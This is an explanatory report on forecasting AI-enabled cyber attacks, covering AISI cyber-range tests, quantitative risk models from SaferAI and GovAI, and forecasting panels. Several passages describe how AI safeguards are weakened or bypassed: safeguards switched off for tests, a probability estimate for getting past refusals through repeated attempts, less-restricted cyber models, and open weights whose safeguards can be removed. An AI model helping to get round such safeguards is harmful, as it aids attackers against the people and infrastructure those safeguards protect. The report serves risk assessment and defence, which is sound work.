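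Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate, since a model with a true rate below 78% would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty. The range had taken five months to build. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

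The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automated protection but no security team to detect and respond to intruders, so the runs could not show whether a model would escape notice. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that some standard Windows protections were off for technical reasons and that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

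The lack of internet access and human help also held the models back, and AISI thinks that better tools or a larger budget could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". Tools can make a large difference. When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. Adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. A forecaster who ranks models by their unaided scores may therefore underestimate what attackers can do with a weaker one.

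Tests on real software show a less abrupt change than Zero Energy, where scores went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to full marks with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compares the same two models on finding new flaws in real products. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

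### Was the Mythos jump overstated?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Sceptics had said in the spring that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched it on many tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe.

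Both sides had evidence because they were often comparing different things. Some of the scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Models had also nearly solved several of the benchmarks, so those scores could no longer distinguish the best models. One of these benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 competition tasks on which forecasters' predictions had also been wrong.

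Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits for flaws it already knows about. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Better models may explain only part of this rise, because Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a software library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

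A sudden jump from a single new model can overturn a three-month forecast, even though a wrong doubling time affects it relatively little. Suppose a forecaster in March 2026 expected progress to continue at its normal rate for the next three months, but a new model added a jump worth seven months. Actual progress would have been about ten months' worth, more than three times the forecast. Over a year, the same jump would have turned twelve months of progress into nineteen, about 60% more than forecast.

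### From capability to incidents

Even a correct forecast of test results does not show whether attackers will adopt a capability or what impact it will have. Lukošiūtė and Swanda criticise this gap. They say impact depends on who adopts the capability, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets less skilled people take part. Quantitative risk models are meant to estimate some of these missing links between test scores and damage.

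Lukošiūtė and Swanda give a cautionary example from research on "adversarial examples", inputs subtly altered so that a machine misreads them. A landmark paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of an attacker using the field's main technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool cameras did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

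Their paper dates from January 2025, and the Zero Energy result weakens part of its argument. The paper gives four reasons for attackers to adopt a tool, and three now look stronger: a run is cheap at $168, an attacker with money could start many at once, and the models needed only a goal. The fourth reason is that a tool helps attackers get past defences, and a test without active defenders provides little evidence about that.

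There is also some evidence that attackers are adopting AI. IAPS describes a campaign in early 2026 in which a single attacker reportedly used AI to automate tasks against nine Mexican government organisations. The attacker compromised hundreds of servers and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records in under two months. But one campaign does not show how common such attacks are, and British officials had still seen no matching rise in exploitation by November.

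### What can change within three months

Access to the best models can change within days, as it did when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), says that access returned in July with the government involved. Companies can also widen access for only some users. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders a version called GPT-5.6-Cyber. In testing, this version answered 95% of requests for advanced security work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A three-month forecast should therefore state what it assumes about access.

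Safeguards can change just as quickly, for better or worse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in eight against Astra would be 1 − 0.915^8, or 51%. The true figure could be well below this, because attempts by the same person are not independent and OpenAI can apply stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. A newly discovered way around the safeguards would quickly raise it.

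Within three months, defenders can find flaws much faster, but many cannot fix them as quickly. During a two-week sprint, AISI used frontier models to find and fix several real faults in a test copy of its own research platform. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Installing fixes is slower, especially in the industrial systems that run power grids and water treatment. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations with such systems. Only 15% applied patches at least monthly, and most sectors did so quarterly or less often. A flaw that a model finds in January may still be unpatched in many of these systems at the end of March.

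Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But some of the best defences do not depend on AI. Martin reports that when models got into real companies' systems during tests over the summer, they mostly used basic means, such as exposed login details, which ordinary security measures can address.

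Access limits and safeguards become much less effective once an open-weight model reaches the same level of capability. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download it, remove the safeguards and run it unobserved. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that got about as far.

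One of the field's more successful forecasts was based on this lag. In spring 2026 IAPS used an estimated seven-month gap between American and Chinese models to predict that Chinese models could match Mythos by November "or sooner". Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, the June model, on three new ranges, although neither completed the hardest one. Since Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, the forecast appears to have been right.

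The gap seems to change slowly, and AISI thinks it has broadly held since July. But a single release can change what attackers have, and nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027, and one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June. The first could therefore appear early in the illustrative question's January-to-March window or after it ends. Both would probably be available for at least half of 2027, which is a reason to expect more of the year's risk to fall after March.

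## Expert estimates and quantitative risk models

To predict harm from an AI model's test score, a forecaster has to estimate how many attackers will use the model, how often they will attack, how often they will succeed and how much harm each success will do. A quantitative risk model takes a separate estimate for each of these and combines them. Hardly any data exist on how AI changes each one, so the people who build risk models mostly ask experts.

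### Four factors multiplied together

SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, made one of the first systematic attempts in two papers from December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack. Each model has the same four factors:

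expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

"Expected" means weighted by probability, so a 20% chance of an attack that costs $10 billion counts as $2 billion. The researchers estimate each factor twice, first for attackers who get no real benefit from AI (the baseline) and then for attackers with a model of a given ability. Uplift is the second result divided by the baseline. Because the factors are multiplied together, if AI raised all four by half, expected harm would be about five times the baseline (1.5^4).

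The chance of success is itself a product. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, divides attacks into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. The SaferAI models treat every tactic they include as a step that the attacker must complete:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

This ignores partial success, such as an intruder who copies half the files before being detected, but it keeps the number of estimates manageable.

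### A worked case: ransomware against smaller firms

In the scenario SaferAI documents most fully, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning it uses ransomware supplied by a larger criminal operation. It gets in through a flaw in a public-facing web application or device, steals data, encrypts the company's files and hopes for a ransom of about $100,000.

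No register of such gangs exists, so SaferAI's researchers estimated their number by starting with all affiliates and narrowing down:

| Who is left | Share kept | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight large ransomware operations | | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people | about a third | 200 |
| Those that attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Those that both encrypt and steal data | 40% | 32 |
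| Those that get in by exploiting a flaw | 29% | about 10 |

The most likely number is 10, with a range from 1 (5th percentile) to 40 (95th percentile). This uncertainty alone could make the yearly harm ten times smaller or four times larger. Some of the shares are weakly supported. The researchers found the evidence on double extortion (encryption combined with theft) "rather unclear" and chose 40% because it came from the most directly usable source. A share of 80% would have doubled the number of gangs.

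Without AI, the baseline chances of success are 60% for initial access, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for encryption. About 30% of victims then pay.

P(files encrypted) = 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.109

P(ransom paid) = 0.109 × 0.30 = 0.033

Of a hundred attempts, about eleven would end with a company's data encrypted and about three with a payment. At $100,000 each, the payments would total about $330,000, and the victims would also have recovery costs. These estimates may be slightly too high because the researchers did not ask their experts about steps that succeed at least 85% of the time, and the calculation leaves out any such steps.

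By the same arithmetic, AI could add more risk by increasing the number of attacks than by making each one more likely to succeed. An AI that made all five technical steps certain to succeed would multiply the number of encrypted companies per attempt by 1/0.109, or about nine. The number of gangs and how often they attack have no similar limit. If AI let ten times as many gangs take part, and the new ones were as skilled as the existing ten, it would do more damage than if it made every technical step certain for the existing ten alone.

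### How the experts gave their estimates

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get numerical estimates from specialists while limiting the influence of dominant participants and first impressions. A common form is the Delphi method, in which people answer separately, see or discuss the group's reasoning, and answer again. SaferAI used a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". For each quantity, experts give their lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

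The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the ransomware scenario above, but each still had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. After the first round, they met online for a discussion led by superforecasters and then gave their final estimates.

A benchmark task defined each level of ability. The experts estimated how the factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve that task and all easier ones. The tasks came from Cybench, the set of hacking-competition problems, and from BountyBench, a collection of real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. Neither benchmark tests social skills, so the experts had to guess what success at finding software flaws implied about negotiating a ransom, which several found hard.

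Their numbers differed because they disagreed about how criminals' businesses work, which better hacking tests would not settle. On the number of gangs, some argued that technical skill was never the main barrier to entry. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to pay a gang with a known name. Others thought newcomers could manage alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. On the number of attempts, AI could save gangs a lot of time, but more attacks would attract more police attention.

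The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Experts whose best guess is far from the group's have reason to give a wider range, but not everyone did. The correlation between distance from the group's best guess and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One participant gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

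### Combining the uncertainties

SaferAI used Monte Carlo simulation because multiplying nine best guesses would hide this disagreement. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. After many runs, the results form a distribution of possible yearly harm. Drawing all the values in a run from one expert keeps together the estimates of an expert who is pessimistic about every factor.

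Lopsided ranges push the average above the best guess. For quantities, SaferAI used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits on the number of gangs, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 13.5, although the most likely number is 10. The means for attempts and damage also exceed their most likely values, so the mean for the whole model can be far above most simulated outcomes. For the human experts' estimates, the mean uplift was outside the middle half of the results.

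The table compares expected harm at the level of AI available in October 2025 with the baseline.

| Attack | Attacker | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | One amateur | Higher (largest relative rise) |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Gang of about ten | Higher |
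| Ransomware, smaller firm | Gang of about ten | Higher |
| Ransomware, large firm | Gang of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading cyber-capable institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major power company | Leading cyber-capable institution | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top unit of a leading state | Lower |

None of the four factors drove the increase in every model, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest cause. The results were also inconsistent on whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

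The two falls are partly an artefact of the estimation method. A language model produced the estimates for every scenario in the table. Its stated rationale was that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It also tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same.

The large rise for phishing is also somewhat doubtful. The language model's reason was that AI helps amateurs research targets and write personalised emails. But the phishing figures for 2023 suggest writing the emails may never have been the hard part.

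SaferAI also modelled an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and its estimate of expected harm rose again. Leading models have since almost solved Cybench, so for factors tied to that benchmark, this scenario is now closer to current models than the one labelled state of the art.

### Language models in place of experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, and few people specialize in both AI and cyber crime. SaferAI's researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the factors while playing each of five roles, including a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

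Human experts and the language model both made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the two can be compared. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so the total uplift based on the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the total based on the language model's.

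The close match on probabilities is therefore less reassuring than it looks. As the worked case shows, AI's effect on quantities has no upper limit, and the substitute experts were most cautious when estimating quantities. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, which no human panel estimated, the published results are lower than a human panel's would have been. A human panel could also have been wrong. Because nobody knows the true uplift, the comparison shows only how closely the two sets of estimates agree, not how accurate they are.

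The language model also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too. The estimates from its five roles agreed more closely than those from the nine people, perhaps only because one model produced all five. A second round of estimates made no significant difference, whereas people in a Delphi study usually improve when they learn each other's reasons.

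### AI and computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), written for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how much AI could increase the damage from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data.

The two main precedents are from 2017. WannaCry, which has been attributed to North Korea, infected about 230,000 systems in seven hours, until a researcher triggered a kill switch that its makers had left in the code. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, infected about 670,000 systems and spread to companies around the world.

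Even the damage from these famous attacks is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage, relying mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down the supply chain. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives $2.6 billion. Their best guess for WannaCry is about $1 billion, and they think it cost $4 billion at most.

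Both attacks could have been far worse. Halstead and Righetti put a worst case in 2017 at around $100 billion. Simple extrapolation gives $3.9 trillion if WannaCry had kept doubling every 1.2 hours on unpatched machines for another 13 hours. They reject that figure because defenders would have disconnected their machines, and because a company that has already stopped work loses little more when its last computers fail.

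They argue that the main obstacle to such worms is getting what they call an elite exploit, one that needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with an administrator's powers, and works on more than ten million systems. Their best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. WannaCry and NotPetya used them within about two months.

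That episode only partly supports the argument. Criminal gangs could download the same exploits, but none launched a major worm. They may have lacked other skills or not wanted to attract so much attention. Before 2005, however, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of machines, so some people would probably do it again if they could.

The GovAI model is simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states, it multiplies the chance that the class is able to launch such a worm by the chance that someone in it is willing. If p is that product for each class, the chance of at least one attack in the year is:

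P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If two classes each have a 10% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected harm. Halstead and Righetti kept the model small because errors in a long list of factors tend to be related and reinforce one another.

Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts also answered a survey in July and August 2025, and thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second wave that winter. In the first wave, respondents estimated the risk for 2026 under two scenarios. In one, AI made no further progress. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had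 no safeguards.

| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, baseline | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if the condition holds | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if the condition holds | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The two baseline chances are the conditional chances divided by the reported increases, 3.5-fold and threefold. As a rough check, one attack on this scale between 2009 and 2025 implies a yearly chance of about 6%, which is close to the superforecasters' figure and half the experts'. A single event is too little evidence to rule out either estimate.

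The baseline damage figures are harder to believe because they are about ten times what the historical record implies. Halstead and Righetti themselves call them implausible. Extreme outcomes may explain part of the excess. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. If the damage were $5 trillion, that chance would add $5 billion to the expected damage, half of the superforecasters' total. Lowering the probability to 0.02% would reduce expected damage by $4 billion a year, but few people can reliably tell the two probabilities apart.

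The agreement on a rough tripling is better evidence because two groups with quite different baselines came to it. It is still the opinion of only 21 people, chosen partly because they were easy to reach, and some of the experts had also commented on drafts of the report.

### How likely is the condition?

The 41% is a conditional forecast, so it cannot serve as the probability of a $10 billion worm in 2026 unless the condition was certain to hold. Getting an overall probability requires one more number, the chance of the condition, written here as c:

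P(attack) = c × P(attack, if the condition holds) + (1 − c) × P(attack, if it does not)

Using the survey's baseline for the second case gives these results:

| Chance that the condition holds | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 5.5% |
| 25% | 19% | 7.5% |
| 75% | 34% | 12.5% |

Among the respondents, the median expert expected AI to meet the condition in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the report's summary. (A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030 for the first wave.) A forecaster who accepted those dates would have used a very low c for 2026, and the 41% would then have raised the overall estimate by only a percentage point or two.

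Halstead and Righetti now say that both dates "appear conservative", meaning too late. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos produced them 181 times. None of the published exploits met all four criteria for an elite exploit, and the closest, against the FreeBSD operating system, affected too few machines. But they could not rule out that a freely downloadable model of this class, without safeguards, would satisfy the condition.

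The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a model, since it performed comparably to Mythos 5 on simulated networks. But breaking into a network is a different task from writing an elite exploit, and no published study has tested whether moderately skilled hackers could write such an exploit with Kimi's help. Still, a value of c near zero would be hard to defend for 2027.

A worm could cause the event in the illustrative question, a day-long outage publicly attributed to AI. Suppose that c is 25% for 2027 and that the survey's estimates for 2026 carry over. AI then adds 0.25 × (41 − 12), or about 7 percentage points, to the experts' chance of a $10 billion worm. If 80% of such worms would cause a long enough outage in one of the two countries, and 30% of those would be publicly attributed to AI before the year ended, worms would contribute 7 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 1.7 points, to the chance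 of a yes. The superforecasters' figures give 0.6 points. The 25%, 80% and 30% are guesses, but worms alone give little reason to change the starting estimate of 16%.

### Conditional estimates and risk thresholds

Conditional estimates are more useful to people who control the condition. A developer that is about to publish a model's weights, and knows from testing that the model can write elite exploits, can set c close to 100%. Halstead and Righetti asked about two alternatives to unrestricted release: keeping the model private and training it to refuse dangerous requests, or giving selected defenders a four-month head start before publishing the weights. The median respondent in each group thought either would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

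A developer or regulator also needs to decide how much risk is too much. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI has no agreed equivalent. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses a threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

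Bayesian networks can connect a test result to such a limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing changes the probability of another. SaferAI's models use these networks to link benchmark scores to yearly losses, so entering a new score updates the probabilities along the chain.

In a simple phishing example with invented numbers, a test result implies a 70% chance that a new model can research victims and write to them individually on a large scale. The chance that yearly phishing losses exceed an agreed limit is 20% if the model can do this and 5% if it can't.

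P(losses exceed the limit) = 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 15.5%

A regulator that tolerated at most a 10% chance would reject the model. If the developer then adds safeguards with a 60% chance of keeping the capability from criminals, the chance that criminals have it falls to 0.70 × 0.40, or 28%. The total chance becomes 0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.05, or 9.2%, which is within the limit. A rule based only on the model's test score would give the same result for both versions.

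The decision depends mostly on the 20%, the number with the least evidence. A network makes this dependence easy to see but can't provide the missing evidence. If fluent, personal emails hardly affect losses, as the 2023 figures suggest, the right number might be 6%. The total without safeguards would then be 5.7%, and the model would pass.

### False precision

Halstead and Righetti accept the common objection that numbers can look more exact than the evidence behind them. To limit this, they give wide ranges and compare the model's results with direct estimates. They argue that qualitative judgement, the usual alternative, is just as open to bias, and that the bias is harder to see. Numerical estimates also show exactly where people disagree, and can guide decisions even when they are right only to within a factor of ten.

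Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, the prediction was clearly wrong.

These replies justify publishing the numbers but don't make them reliable. Wide ranges reflect experts' doubts about each factor, but not a mistake they all share or a step missing from the model. The test Murray and colleagues propose also needs a record of losses caused by AI, and nobody keeps one. Total losses could stay flat because the model was wrong or because better defences cancelled out a real increase.

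Both teams are modest about their results. SaferAI's researchers warn readers not to treat their figures as a forecast of real risk levels, and recommend them only for comparisons, such as which attacks or stages deserve attention first. GovAI's survey also helps show where more research would be useful. Its respondents disagreed most about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level groups are.

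Relative estimates fail when an attack has never happened. If the baseline number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. SaferAI gives the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. A forecaster would have to estimate the new number of attackers directly.

None of these models gives a tested probability for the next three months. SaferAI assumes that attackers already have full use of the AI and leaves out how defenders would respond, so its models compare two scenarios without estimating how long the change from one to the other would take. GovAI at first asked about attackers' abilities and willingness over three months, then switched to twelve months because it wanted to estimate yearly risk.

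The timing of the risk could matter more than the yearly total. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months, while users are still installing patches. After six to twelve months, software that developers have checked with the same AI begins to replace older versions, and the effect could reverse. If they are right, a major model release in January would put much of the year's added risk into the first quarter, and dividing a yearly estimate evenly would understate that quarter's risk.

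## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and AI forecasters

The risk models are based on a few specialists' answers, and there are no outcomes to compare their results with. Forecasting panels and platforms ask many people simpler questions tied to specific dates and publish one combined figure for the group. The outcomes of some of their questions about AI and hacking are now known.

### How many answers become one forecast

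Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, takes the median forecast for yes-or-no questions. When a question has several options, it takes the median for each and rescales them to add up to 100%. For quantities, it averages forecasters' probability distributions. Its public community figure also gives recent forecasts more weight. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 19 cents serves as a group probability of 19%.

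An average forecast can never have a worse Brier score than its members have on average. Suppose three people give an event 10%, 20% and 60%, which makes the average 30%. If the event doesn't happen, their own scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, or 0.137 on average, while the 30% forecast scores 0.09. If it does happen, the figures are 0.537 and 0.49. The gap is 0.047 both times because it equals the variance of the three answers:

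score of the average = average score − variance of the answers

The more people disagree, the more they gain by averaging. One of them may still beat the group, but nobody knows in advance which one. The median isn't guaranteed to match the members' average score. Here it is 20%, which scores 0.64 if the event happens, worse than that average. But one extreme answer hardly affects the median. If the third person had said 99%, the average would have risen to 43%, while the median would have stayed at 20%.

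Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If each of n forecasters has the same expected squared error v, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

expected squared error of the average = v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters reduce the error to 55% of v, and 421 reduce it only to 50%. Even a large crowd can therefore be wrong if its members read the same news.

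Adding weak forecasters can also make a group less accurate. Metaculus tested this with AI forecasters in spring 2026, using a scale on which zero means as accurate as a team of ten professional human forecasters. The best single system scored −4.5, and teams of two to ten systems scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse than those smaller teams.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

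AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), so the horizon was about a year. Two of the questions were about hacking. The table adds two others for comparison, using results from Epoch AI.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Level when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
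|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI raises its cyber risk rating from low to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was far off only on Cybench. It was close or fairly close on four other benchmarks, which tested mathematics, computer use, programming and machine-learning research. The respondents were not sceptical about AI. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

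Epoch AI offers two explanations, based on answers from the few dozen respondents who gave reasons. Some thought the benchmark looked hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because they thought evidence of strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. However, Anthropic published a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks that the company had set up, according to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra.

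The organisers also gave respondents an outdated baseline. Binksmith and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers later learned a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would bring 45% to 72%, so the outdated baseline could account for half of the 20-point miss.

OpenAI's rating changed early in the period, when Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks, reached the medium level before the company replaced its rating system in April 2025. At a constant hazard rate, a 60% chance over a year implies about a 20% chance in the first three months. The forecast's Brier score on this one event was 0.16, better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. The question was about what OpenAI would report, so it measured capability and company policy rather than attacks.

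Cotra came third in the survey but overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. For 2026, she forecast that models would reach a 24-hour time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reports that this already seemed clearly too low by early March. Her strong record in one year therefore did not indicate whether her forecast for the next would be too high or too low.

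AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, with no separate heading for cyber attacks. The survey closed on 25 January, and its questions run to the end of the year. Three AI Futures Project staff had forecast Cybench results particularly well in the previous round.

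### What experts expect the FBI to report

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel that answers new questions every few weeks. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its waves have covered subjects including robotics, security and geopolitics. In wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the yearly losses that cybercrime victims report to the FBI.

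The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for forecasts conditional on two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's forecasts from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, next to what losses would be if they kept growing by 26% a year.

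| Losses for the year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | 26% yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $84 billion |

The 26% is the recent annual growth in losses, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $16.6 billion in 2024 (FBI, 2025) and almost $21 billion in 2025. Both of the experts' median forecasts for 2031 are below that trend, even though many panellists argued that AI favours attackers. They may expect growth to slow as the total gets larger, as it often does. In the rapid scenario, they gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more.

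The FBI should publish the official figure for 2026 in about April 2027, since its last report came out on 6 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Nobody will know then which of the two forecasts to score, because the conditions describe AI in 2030, and by 2030 the world may fit neither description. If the FBI reports $28 billion, that figure will be $3 billion from both medians. FRI could have avoided the problem by using a condition with the same deadline as the forecast, such as a model's score on a named test by December 2026.

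Part of the $6 billion gap between the two forecasts for 2026 comes from treating the condition as evidence about 2026. The experts presumably reasoned that if AI is very advanced by 2030, it was probably already improving quickly in 2026. Progress in 2029 can't cause losses in 2026, so the gap is also easy to misread as the damage that faster AI would do.

Most of the reported losses come from fraud, and the panellists' reasons fit this. They mostly mentioned deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages.

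Another question in wave 9 is closer to severe cyber attacks. FRI asked for the probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought there was a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters by 2031, or between 3% and 4% a year if the risk is spread evenly over five years. Forecasters most often named cyber attacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes, but the estimate covers every cause. The estimate is compatible with the 16% starting estimate for the illustrative question, because a day-long outage is a far less severe event.

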